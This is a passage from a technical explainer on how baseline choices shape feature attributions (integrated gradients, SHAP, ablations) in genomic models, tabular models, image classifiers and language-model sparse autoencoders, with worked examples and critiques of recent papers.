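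Shuffling the sequence produces a baseline made of real letters. The usual method preserves the number of each pair of neighbouring letters. *UniChrom* explains that this keeps the overall composition, such as the share of G and C, while breaking up motifs. Using this baseline assumes that composition is background and that the attributions should explain the effect of letter order. If a network has learned that DNA rich in G and C tends to be active, a high share of G and C raises the output for the shuffled copies too, so its effect largely cancels out.

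In an extreme case, the shuffled baseline hides everything. A sequence consisting only of A's has just one shuffle, which is itself, so every letter scores 0 whatever the network has learned about long runs of A's. The same happens to CGCGCG when the shuffle has to preserve neighbouring pairs. In ordinary sequences the effect is milder. If 60% of the shuffled copies have an A at the position in the example, 10% a C, 10% a G and 20% a T, the observed A scores

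$$0.6\cdot 0 + 0.1\cdot 0.2 + 0.1\cdot 0.1 + 0.2\cdot 0.3 = 0.09$$

instead of 0.15, because so many copies already match it.

*Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling* builds its baseline by shuffling 100 randomly chosen regulatory sequences rather than the sequence under study. The baseline then reflects the composition of regulatory DNA in general, so the studied sequence's composition can be given credit if it is unusual.

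A program also has to add up the four entries at each position. When the baseline has a C where the sequence has an A, the A entry gets +0.9 and the C entry −0.7, for a total of 0.2. Multiplying the entries by the one-hot table, as some pipelines do, would keep only the 0.9 and bring back the hidden constant.

Recent genomic studies tend to adopt one of these baselines without testing the alternatives. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements*, published in 2025, uses 20 shuffled copies. A 2026 review, *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, warns that results depend on the baseline and on whether a test deletes, shuffles or replaces letters.

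*A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction*, also from 2026, does test attribution methods, by corrupting high-scoring genetic variants and checking how quickly accuracy falls. But all the methods that need a baseline use the average genotype, which standardisation turns into zeros. These zeros represent the average, as with standardised laboratory values, though the study interprets them as an absence of genetic information. If people carry 0, 1 or 2 copies of a variant and the average is 1, everyone with one copy is encoded as 0.

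### Reference categories in ordinary tables

In ordinary tables, the one-hot columns for a categorical variable also sum to one in every row, so a linear model with a bias and a column for every category has no unique solution. Statisticians usually fix this by dropping the column for one category, called the reference category. Members of that category then have zeros in all the remaining columns.

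Suppose a linear risk score is 1 for people who never smoked, 2 for former smokers and 4 for current smokers. If the analyst drops "never", the model is $f = 1 + \text{former} + 3\cdot\text{current}$. If the analyst drops "current", it is $f = 4 - 3\cdot\text{never} - 2\cdot\text{former}$. The predictions are identical, but the attributions for smoking are not:

| Comparison | Never | Former | Current |
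|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline, "never" dropped | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| Zero baseline, "current" dropped | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Average of the three categories | −1.33 | −0.33 | +1.67 |
| Population with 60% never, 20% former, 20% current | −0.8 | +0.2 | +2.2 |

In the second row, smoking is missing from the explanation even though a current smoker has the highest risk. Only the differences between categories are the same in every row. For example, current smokers always score 3 more than people who never smoked.

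Dropping a category has one advantage over keeping all the columns, because the all-zeros baseline then describes a real kind of person, such as somebody who never smoked, rather than somebody who belongs to no category.

Software often drops whichever category comes first in the alphabet, which here would be "current". Researchers who model protein sequences choose the dropped state more deliberately. *Inference of compressed Potts graphical models* (2019) lists three common choices: the most frequent state at each position, the least frequent one and the state in a natural reference sequence. It also notes that the convention for fitting a model can differ from the one for analysing it. An analyst can therefore train the smoking model with any category dropped, then convert the scores to a comparison useful to a doctor.

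## Image classifiers that respond to what is absent

An Irish setter and a Sussex spaniel are both brown gun dogs with drooping ears. A network can recognise a setter by the setter's features, but it can also learn to lower the "Irish setter" score whenever it detects a spaniel's snout. The score for a photograph of a setter then depends partly on the absence of a spaniel's snout.

In the earlier cases, the missing feature had a fixed place in the input. Vaccination had a column, and an absent letter of DNA had its own entry in the one-hot table. A missing snout has no such place. The pixels where it might have been show grass or the setter's fur, and no pixel value means "no spaniel's snout". Storing black as −1 instead of 0 changes the numbers for the grass and the fur, but an attribution map can still highlight only grass and fur.

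A different generic baseline usually doesn't help either. Black, grey, blurred and noisy images contain no spaniel's snout, so a snout detector should be inactive at both ends of IG's path, and its effect cancels out of $f(x) - f(x')$. If the 1,000 ImageNet classes are equally common, expected gradients would draw a photograph of a Sussex spaniel as a baseline once in 1,000 draws on average. Even then, the credit would go to whichever pixels the snout occupied in that photograph.

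### A negative weight and a positive input

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this kind of dependence an encoded absence. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given image if adding the concept to that image lowers the neuron's activation:

$$f_j(x \text{ with the concept}) < f_j(x \text{ without the concept}).$$

Here, a concept is any group of image patterns that affect the neuron in the same way, such as pictures of spaniels' snouts. The neuron can be inside the network or one of its outputs. By this definition, the hospital's risk score encodes the absence of a vaccination.

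A simple circuit for this has a negative weight from a detector of the concept and a positive input from somewhere else. If $p$ is the strength of the setter's features and $q$ the strength of the spaniel's snout, the neuron could compute

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q).$$

The unit outputs 1 when the setter's features are present without a spaniel's snout ($p=1$, $q=0$) and 0 when both are present. Without the positive input $p$, it would output 0 with or without the snout, because ReLU never goes below 0. This is the AND-NOT alarm from the hand-worked model, with the setter's features in place of the fever. The positive input can also be a constant bias or an average over the previous layer.

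The fruit fly's visual system contains a similar circuit. Certain cells respond to rightward motion and are inhibited by leftward motion, which helps the fly tell ordinary rightward motion from an approaching predator, whose growing outline moves in several directions at once. Hesse and colleagues built by hand a small network that works the same way. When they applied IG to its output for rightward motion, the map showed that motion but did not show that the output also depended on the absence of leftward motion.

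Almost any neuron with a negative weight from a working detector will satisfy the definition in some image, so the size of the effect matters more than whether a neuron qualifies.

### An image without a green pixel

Hesse and colleagues also trained a network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. They used 20,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, each black except for 8 to 12 pixels in mixtures of red and blue. Half of the images also had one green pixel. The network had two layers with two channels each, no biases, and separate outputs for "green" and "no green". After training, the "no green" output had a positive weight from a channel that detects red and blue and a negative weight from a channel that detects green.

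Suppose, as a made-up example, that each red or blue pixel adds 0.1 to the network's "no green" score and a green pixel subtracts 2. An image with ten red and blue pixels scores 1, and the same image with a green pixel added scores −1. For the image without green, IG with a black baseline attributes 0.1 to each of the ten pixels and 0 to the rest. These attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires. But red and blue pixels are equally common in images with and without green, so IG attributes the whole score to pixels that don't help to tell the two apart.

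This example is easier than a photograph because the missing concept is a colour, so a single-colour baseline can show its absence, which it could not do for a snout. If the baseline were green everywhere, every black pixel would get a score of 2 for not being green and every red or blue pixel would get 2.1. The absence would be spread over all 1,024 pixels, since the green pixel could have been anywhere.

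### Explaining the score on images of other classes

Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to standard methods. The first, non-target attribution, moves the explanation to images that contain the concept:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as "Irish setter".
2. Take images of other classes, including spaniels.
3. Compute the attributions for the "Irish setter" score on those images with an ordinary method such as IG.
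4. Look for regions with negative scores.

In the green-pixel example, this means explaining the "no green" score on an image that has a green pixel. The ten red and blue pixels still get 0.1 each, but the green pixel now gets −2. The calculation and baseline are the same as before, but the green pixel gets a nonzero attribution this time because it is in the image and differs from black.

The attributions need their signs, because a map of absolute values, like those of Clark and colleagues, would show that the green pixel matters but not that it lowers the score. Non-target attribution also keeps the weaknesses of its baseline, so a black baseline would still hide the black face of a Leonberger.

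Attribution maps are noisy, so a negative score is only a clue. To check such a score, Hesse and colleagues inserted the concept into images that lacked it. Adding a green pixel to the images without one lowered the average "no green" output from 0.22 to −0.11.

The number of maps can also become a problem. Explaining each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for its own class takes 50,000 maps, but explaining each for all 1,000 classes takes 50 million. Hesse and colleagues therefore tried selecting images in advance by how strongly they suppressed a channel. The negative attribution averaged 178 for ten such images per channel, compared with 112 for ten random images. The selection works to some extent, but random photographs also produce a lot of negative attribution, from noise or other suppressing features.

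### Finding the inputs that suppress a neuron

The second change is to feature visualisation, which shows what a neuron responds to by finding the inputs that activate it most. For a neuron that encodes the absence of a concept, those inputs lack the concept, so Hesse and colleagues search for the input that minimises the activation instead. They measure the activation before the ReLU, because the ReLU would output 0 for both a strongly suppressed neuron and an inactive one. The input can be an image optimised from random noise or a patch cut from a real photograph.

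Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had minimised activations before, and neuroscientists now use a similar approach. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) runs 1.2 million photographs through a computer model of neurons in the monkey's visual cortex and selects those predicted to excite or suppress each neuron most. Many of these neurons fire steadily even without a preferred image, so an unwanted feature can reduce their activity. This steady firing serves the same role as the positive input in the artificial circuit.

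Hesse and colleagues tested whether ordinary image classifiers encode absences. For each channel in a network's last layer, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most, pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the activation again. The table shows averages over all channels.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
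|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

A random patch made little difference, so the large drop with the least activating patches isn't just caused by the photograph looking odd. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that splits the photograph into small pieces, the table instead gives the lowest activation among those pieces, because the network's summary of the whole photograph barely changed when patches were pasted in.

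The drop in VGG19 probably overstates the effect on the rest of the network. With patches of 64 × 64 pixels, the average fell to −0.38. It could fall below zero only because it was measured before the ReLU, which keeps negative values from reaching later layers.

Hesse and colleagues also count how many channels respond differently to their least activating patches than to random ones. The difference was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. They conclude that most channels encode absences. But they chose the eight least activating patches for each channel from a very large collection, so some difference was almost certain for any channel with negative weights.

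Testing whether the network's predictions change is more informative. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a patch showing another breed's face is also direct evidence for that breed. When they allowed the patches to suppress neurons but not to activate any neuron more strongly, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone therefore changes some predictions, though most of the 84% seems to come from what the patches add. Hesse and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they chose the patches using only one channel.

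They also looked at what suppresses the channels that matter most for a class, and in their examples it was often a similar class. For example, patches showing Leonbergers suppress a channel that responds to Border Collies. This makes sense, since ruling out similar breeds helps a classifier more than ruling out cars. But the evidence comes from only three channels, and for each one they picked, from eight candidate patches, three that showed a single concept. The full sets for two of the channels show several unrelated concepts.

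An earlier method by Mu and Andreas (2020) describes neurons with logical rules such as "water but NOT blue". When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concepts that these rules exclude, the activations fell no further than with random patches (from 2.53 to 2.51 in VGG19). In these rules, NOT means that the neuron tends to be active where the concept is absent. A neuron for dogs is rarely active where there are clouds, but that doesn't mean a cloud would suppress it.

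### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Encoded absences matter when someone tries to remove a bias. In ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions, and a network can learn to use them as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias in a training set of 1,168 images by adding an artificial patch to every benign photograph and to none of the malignant ones.

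A common remedy is to add a penalty during training whenever the patch receives a lot of attribution. With $A_{\text{benign}}$ for the patch's average absolute attribution to the "benign" score, the training minimises

$$\text{classification error} + 2\lambda\,A_{\text{benign}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network can still use the patch in another way. Its prediction depends on which of two scores is higher, so it can ignore the patch when computing the "benign" score and let the patch lower the "malignant" score. The "malignant" score then encodes the absence of a patch. Hesse and colleagues close this route by dividing the penalty between the two scores:

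$$\text{classification error} + \lambda\,(A_{\text{benign}} + A_{\text{malignant}}).$$

The second term is a non-target attribution, because it explains the "malignant" score on photographs of benign lesions. The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs.

| Correction | Patches on benign lesions, as in training | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
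| Presence only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Without a correction, the network does no better than chance when the patches are removed, and it misclassifies nearly every image when they are swapped. Correcting for both presence and absence helps most in the last column.

Hesse and colleagues conclude that their correction removes the bias, since the corrected network and one trained without patches both reach 0.81. That comparison can't support this, because the photographs in the middle column contain no patches that could mislead the network. The last column shows that a patch can still make the corrected network miss a cancer. It recognises 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one, although this is a substantial improvement on the 17% recognised with the older correction.

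When only half of the training photographs followed the biased pattern, accuracy with the patches switched was 0.41 without a correction, 0.46 with the older correction and 0.64 with the new one. On photographs without patches, the three networks were almost equal, at 0.82 to 0.83, so an ordinary test on such photographs would not have revealed the problem.

The correction roughly doubled the amount of computation. The experiment also shows that negative scores can be unreliable on their own. On malignant photographs without a patch, the "malignant" score already had an average negative attribution of 927, and inserting a patch raised it to 1,469. All the tests used image classifiers, so they don't show how common encoded absences are in other kinds of network.

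### Pertinent negatives and the black background

Doctors have long recorded informative absences, which they call pertinent negatives, as part of a diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the lack of chills and sputum points to flu. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to neural networks in *Explanations based on the Missing*. For a handwritten 3, their method finds a short horizontal stroke at the top that would turn the digit into a 5, and explains that the network classifies the image as a 3 partly because that stroke is missing.

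The method searches for a small addition $\delta$ to the image $x$ that changes the predicted class. Leaving out an optional term that keeps the result realistic, it minimises

$$c\cdot\max\Big\{f_t(x+\delta) - \max_{i\neq t} f_i(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\Big\} + \beta\,\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2,$$

where $t$ is the original class. The first part falls as another class overtakes $t$, until it leads by $\kappa$. The other two parts keep the addition small and limited to few pixels. The method may only brighten pixels, because it treats black as absence and anything brighter as presence.

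The method changes the feature and looks at the result, much like switching a yes-or-no answer to its opposite, so it avoids the multiplication by zero that hid the unvaccinated patient's status. It works well for tables in which 0 means "no". Dhurandhar and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts a company's invoices by risk, using facts such as whether the supplier is registered. Experts reviewed 45 invoices and accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives.

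Black is a poor stand-in for absence in colour photographs, where it can be the colour of a dog's nose or a killer whale. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested using an image's most common pixel value instead. A year later, much the same team (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explained in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* that this kind of rule fails because the background can be any colour. If the background is brighter than the object, brightening the object's pixels makes the object disappear, although the method counts this as adding something.

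One solution is to add named concepts instead of brightness. For portraits, separate classifiers measure attributes such as glasses, a smile or a moustache. A generative model then alters the portrait until the prediction changes, with a penalty for lowering any attribute or raising more of them than necessary. This gives readable explanations, such as "the prediction would have been different if the person had been smiling." But someone has to supply the attributes or train a model to find them, and the explanation can't mention the absence of anything else.

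*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is the same problem as finding a counterfactual, a slightly changed input that gets a different prediction. Pertinent negatives are therefore a narrower category than encoded absences. If adding a spaniel's snout to the image would lower the "Irish setter" score from 0.99 to 0.80 without changing the predicted breed, the snout's absence is encoded, but the snout isn't a pertinent negative.

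### A baseline that contains the concept

IG can also show a missing concept if the baseline is a copy of the image with the concept added. In the green-pixel example, the image that scores 1 can be compared with a baseline that adds one green pixel and scores −1. The two differ only at that pixel, so IG attributes the whole difference, +2, to it. The pixel is black in the image being explained, and its attribution now correctly reflects the absence of green.

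In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on artificial images that contain two of three shapes: triangles, squares and discs. A network had to name the missing shape. As the baseline for each image, they used a generative model's translation of it into another class. To score an attribution map, they copied its highlighted regions from the original image into the translation and measured how quickly the original prediction returned. The best possible score is 1.

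| Map | Missing shape | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| IG, translated image as baseline | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Plain difference between the two images | 0.91 | 0.63 |

With a zero baseline, IG explained the missing shape no better than a random map. With the translated image as the baseline, it did almost twice as well, but so did simply subtracting one image from the other, which doesn't use the network's gradients. Nearly all of the improvement for the shapes therefore came from the translated image. IG did improve on subtraction in the second data set, microscope images of synapses in the fruit fly's brain, where the translated images also differ from the originals in ways that matter less to the network. In both data sets, the test favours the translated baseline because it uses the same translated image as its substitute, which is the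 circularity described earlier for removal tests.

The translation also mixes absence with presence. Every image has exactly two kinds of shape, so an image without discs can only become one without squares if discs replace the squares. The squares' pixels then get credit both for showing a square and for not showing a disc. Hesse and colleagues make this objection to counterfactual explanations in general, because replacing part of an image also deletes what was there. The objection doesn't apply to the green pixel, which replaces only black background.

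The approach works best when the missing feature has a known location. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, a disease can appear as a missing wave of muscle contractions, which leaves low pixel values because the pressure is low. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* explains that a zero baseline matches the image where the wave should be, so the most important region loses its attribution. Using a generated recording of the same patient with a normal wave as the baseline restores the contrast. Only one of the paper's two generators uses feedback from the classifier, so the baseline need not depend on the network under study.

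A setter's photograph has no such place for a spaniel's snout. The generator would have to put one somewhere, and the map would highlight that spot as if it were special. Eckstein and colleagues also train one generator for every pair of classes, which would mean 499,500 generators for ImageNet, and they warn that the classes must look fairly similar for the translation to work. Real images of the opposite class can replace generated ones. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains tumours in tissue slides by using patches from slides without tumours as baselines. This is practical with only two classes, but for the setter somebody would first have to know that spaniels are the right comparison.

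Non-target attribution and minimisation can supply that knowledge, but neither measures how much the missing snout contributed to one particular setter's score. To measure this, a user can paste the suppressing patch into the setter's photograph, as Hesse and colleagues did in their tests, and record how far the score falls. Pasting a random patch in the same spot shows how much of the fall comes from covering part of the picture.

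## Word vectors and internal features in language models

A language model uses a table to convert each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a vector. In GPT-2 Small, that vector has 768 numbers, all set by training. Normally no token has a vector of all zeros, and nobody defines what such a vector means in the way that a hospital defines 0 to mean unvaccinated.

To explain an output, a program computes IG for every number in every vector and adds up the scores for each token. A token whose vector equals the baseline vector scores zero, so the choice of baseline affects which words are left out of the explanation.

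### The argument from short vectors

Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline of zeros for a question classifier and a translation system. They concede that a vector of zeros, unlike a black image, is not a valid input. They use it anyway because, they argue, training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a word with no importance would, in the limit, have a vector of zeros. They report no measurements of vector lengths.

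The argument is plausible for a small classifier that learns its word vectors from scratch. Each training example moves the vectors of its words in whichever direction improves the prediction. The word "the" appears in all kinds of questions, so its updates largely cancel and its vector stays near its short, random starting value. The word "when" usually signals a question about a date, so its updates add up and its vector grows longer.

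But a network's predictions don't determine how long its word vectors are. Suppose each vector has only one number, and a sentiment model multiplies it by 2 and adds up the results. We can add 1 to every word's number and subtract 2 from the output for every word in the text. The predictions stay the same, but the scores with a zero baseline change:

| Word | Number | Score | Number after the shift | Score after the shift |
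|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | +0.2 | 1.1 | +2.2 |
| wonderful | 1.5 | +3 | 2.5 | +5 |
| terrible | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Kindermans and colleagues applied this shift to handwritten digits. Training from short starting vectors would not normally produce the last two columns, so the 2017 argument still holds for networks trained on the task that the user wants explained. It is weaker for a general language model, which learns to predict text. The word "the" is useful for that because a noun often follows, even if it carries no information about sentiment. Many language models also rescale vectors to a standard size before each layer processes them, so a short vector needn't have a small effect.

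### Zero, padding and mask baselines

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared four baselines on BERTAgent, a version of the language model RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. The baselines replaced every word with zeros, the average of all word vectors, the padding token that fills up short texts, or the mask token that hides a word during training. The 4,735 texts were tweets, sentences from film reviews and sentences from stories about verbal abuse.

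A deletion test removed the highest-scoring words. A second test kept only those words and measured how far the rating moved, where less movement is better. The differences between baselines were weak. The zero, padding and average baselines did about equally well, and the mask baseline did consistently worst.

Aghababaei and colleagues prefer zeros mainly because the model rated that baseline closest to 0 for most text lengths, so the attribution scores nearly add up to the text's rating. This is a sensible reason for BERTAgent, where 0 lies between positive and negative ratings. It is weak evidence for or against the 2017 argument, since they didn't measure whether unimportant words had short vectors, and another model might rate a text of zeros very differently.

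*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* recommends the opposite choice. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a baseline is valid only if the model has trained on it. Vectors of zeros and random tokens fail this test, so the output they produce shows how the model extrapolates. The paper therefore includes masking in the model's training and scores token $i$ by

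$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $\ell_y$ is the model's score for the predicted token $y$ and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with token $i$ masked. This is occlusion with a trained baseline.

The two results are compatible. RoBERTa also trains with masks, but it normally hides only about 15% of the tokens, so a text made up entirely of masks is unlike its training data. Masking one token at a time stays much closer to training. However, a mask represents an unknown word rather than the absence of a word, so masking can give low scores to words that the context already implies. In "the United States of America", a model can predict a masked "of" from its neighbours, so the output hardly changes and "of" scores close to zero.

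Researchers still use different baselines. *Noiser* (2025) uses zero vectors as the baseline for integrated gradients when comparing attribution methods for large language models. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) replaces the user's text with padding tokens, or with the end-of-text token if the model has no padding token. Models usually learn to ignore padding, so training doesn't determine how they behave when they have to process it.

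In one of its methods, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) replaces every token ID with 0 and looks up the matching vectors. This 0 is only a position in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, token 0 is the exclamation mark, so this rule would compare a story with a row of exclamation marks.

*LIG* (2026), which applies IG inside single layers, builds its baseline by replacing all other tokens with copies of the token whose output it explains. That token doesn't change, so its own score is zero. The method instead rescales the token's score from a zero baseline and uses that. If the zero baseline gives the token 3 and the others 6 in total, and the copied-token baseline gives the others 4, the token receives $3\cdot 4/6 = 2$. The scores then add up to 6, although the output differs from that of the copied-token baseline by only 4.

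One advantage of text over a table is that a writer can state an absence in words. Aghababaei and colleagues found that in a sentence containing "not lazy", "not" received most of the score. But a word the writer left out has no token, so none of these baselines can give it a score. If the model responds to the word's absence, the evidence has to come from inside the network.

### Features that are switched off

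Each layer of a language model turns its vectors into new ones, called activations. Their individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation $a$ as a sum of learned directions:

$$a \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, $z_j$ is how strongly it is active, and $b$ is a constant. There are far more features than numbers in the activation, but nearly all of the $z_j$ are zero for any given token. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies autoencoders that keep 16 of 32,768 features per token for the small language model Pythia-70M. Researchers guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

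Suppose a feature represents sarcasm and has a weight of −3 in a linear score for positive reviews. It is active in 10% of reviews, always with a strength of 8, so its average across all reviews is 0.8.

| Review | Strength | Score, zero baseline | Score, mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sarcastic | 0 | $-3\,(0-0) = 0$ | $-3\,(0-0.8) = +2.4$ |
| Sarcastic | 8 | $-3\,(8-0) = -24$ | $-3\,(8-0.8) = -21.6$ |

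The lack of sarcasm raises the first review's score by 2.4 compared with an average review. This is an encoded absence, like the absence of a spaniel's snout, but sarcasm has its own entry in the list of features, as vaccination did in the hospital's table.

Researchers often test a feature by zero ablation, which sets its strength to zero and runs the rest of the model again. As with occlusion, a feature whose strength is already zero shows no effect, whatever its weight.

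*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes features whose ablation effect is exactly zero but which have strong effects when forced on. They arise when two concepts share one direction with opposite signs. The autoencoder only passes positive values, so one concept never activates the feature. Forcing the feature to a negative value revealed this hidden concept and produced some of the most specific effects in the audit. Because the autoencoder can't produce that negative value itself, the experiment shows effects the direction can have but doesn't establish that it had them on any actual input.

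### Four substitutes for an activation

Zero ablation is older than its use on sparse features. Researchers also apply it to larger components, such as attention heads, which move information between tokens. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare it with three general alternatives. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average over a set of texts, and resample ablation substitutes its value on another text drawn at random. Their own method, optimal ablation, substitutes the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage on average:

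$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal output for text $X$, $M(X,a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them.

In a linear model, mean and resample ablation agree on average, but a single ReLU is enough to separate them. Let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(5-3z)$, where $z$ is the strength of the sarcasm feature. It is 5 for an ordinary review and 0 for a sarcastic one. With squared error as the loss, the four methods give:

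| Ablation | Substitute for $z$ | Credit for the lack of sarcasm | Average error over all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 0.8 | 2.4 | 5.86 |
| Resample | 0 in 90% of draws, 8 in 10% | 0.5 on average | 4.5 |
| Optimal | 0.17 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

Mean ablation does the most damage because it represents every review as slightly sarcastic, and no real review is. Zero ablation does nearly as well as the best constant because zero is already the right value for 90% of the reviews. It leaves those reviews unchanged, so it can't assign any credit to their lack of sarcasm.

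There is no such reason to treat zero as normal for attention heads and other ordinary components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value for them and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can do harm. All components read from and write to a shared stream of activations, so later components can receive inputs unlike any they received in training. In its experiments, zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

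Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. The replacement deletes information about the text, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. They measured the total damage in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". Optimal ablation replaces the output with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component, its damage was 11.1% of that from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. They attribute the rest to spoofing, because the optimal constant also contains no information about the particular sentence.

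Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, so a more independent check is to compare its ranking of the components with that of counterfactual ablation, which takes a component's value from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Of the four methods, all but zero ablation depend on which texts they average over or draw from. If a researcher uses only sincere reviews, the sarcasm feature has an average of 0, resampling always draws 0, and 0 is an optimal constant, so none of the methods gives the feature's inactivity any credit. Optimal ablation measures a component's importance across a whole task, so a researcher who wants to explain one review may prefer a different comparison.

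### SHAP scores for sparse features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution scores for sparse features predict the effect of changing those features. They used film reviews, GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to recognise positive reviews from the features at the last token. A linear probe using all the features was 76.1% accurate, and a probe with a hidden layer of ReLU units using 116 features was 73.5% accurate.

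Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP, IG, gradient × input with the baseline subtracted, and the probes' own weights. SHAP used 100 training reviews as its comparison group, and the two gradient methods used the average of those reviews. They chose the average because about 87% of feature values are zero, and a zero baseline would have given all of these a score of zero. They don't specify which features the 87% covers. An average review activates about 23 of the 116 features, which leaves 80% at zero.

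The experiment measured each feature's real effect by changing it inside GPT-2 and recording how far the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifted. The table gives the rank correlations between the attributions and the effects of strengthening each of the 116 features at the last token.

| Method | Linear probe, size | Linear probe, direction | ReLU probe, size | ReLU probe, direction |
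|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| IG | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient × (input − baseline) | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 | −0.011 | no sign available |

Only the correlations above 0.25 remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. On the ReLU probe, SHAP and the two gradient methods agreed with one another much better, at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that any of them has found the features that matter. Their conclusion is convincing, though the experiment covers only one task and one small model from 2019. The attributions also explain the probes' outputs, while the effects were measured in GPT-2 itself.

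The mean baseline may be responsible for the poor results on direction. With the linear probe, a feature's average score over the 2,000 test reviews is

$$w_j\,(\bar x_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is its weight, $\bar x_j$ its average in the test reviews and $\mu_j$ its average in the 100 comparison reviews. Both groups are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between the averages is mostly chance, and so is the sign of the score. A correlation near zero is what one would expect. The size of the score can still be informative, because chance differences tend to be larger for features that vary a lot and have large weights.

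Scores for individual reviews don't cancel in this way. When Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero, the linear probe's scores for the review being tested had a correlation of 0.414 with the size of the effects, compared with −0.269 for the average scores. But many features with high average scores were inactive in that review, so setting them to zero changed nothing. Among active features alone, the review's own scores had no advantage, with a correlation of 0.202 compared with 0.285 for the average scores. For the same reason, zero ablation can't test the scores that the mean baseline gives to inactive features.

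They also edited 100 pairs of sentences so that the cause of the change was known. In some pairs they deleted the only word that expressed sentiment, and in others they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well the attributions picked out the features whose activity had changed. SHAP scored 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the right direction for 77% of the deletions.

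Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The formula offers another explanation. If an edit switches the sarcasm feature on, the feature's score is −21.6, which stands out, but if an edit switches it off, the score is +2.4, the same as in any other review without sarcasm. With the mean baseline, an inactive feature gets a nonzero score, but that score doesn't show whether the feature was active before the edit.

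Using the original sentence as the baseline would solve this, since the score becomes $-3\,(0-8) = +24$. Xie and Al-Moubayed ruled out this baseline for their test because the scores would be proportional to the changes they were meant to detect. But it is the right comparison for a user who wants to know the effect of a missing word.

A feature may also be inactive at one token and active at another. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found 548 cases in which zeroing a feature had a non-negligible effect. In 213 of them, the feature never fired at the final token, so a probe reading only that token would have missed it.

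### Inactive features in circuit graphs

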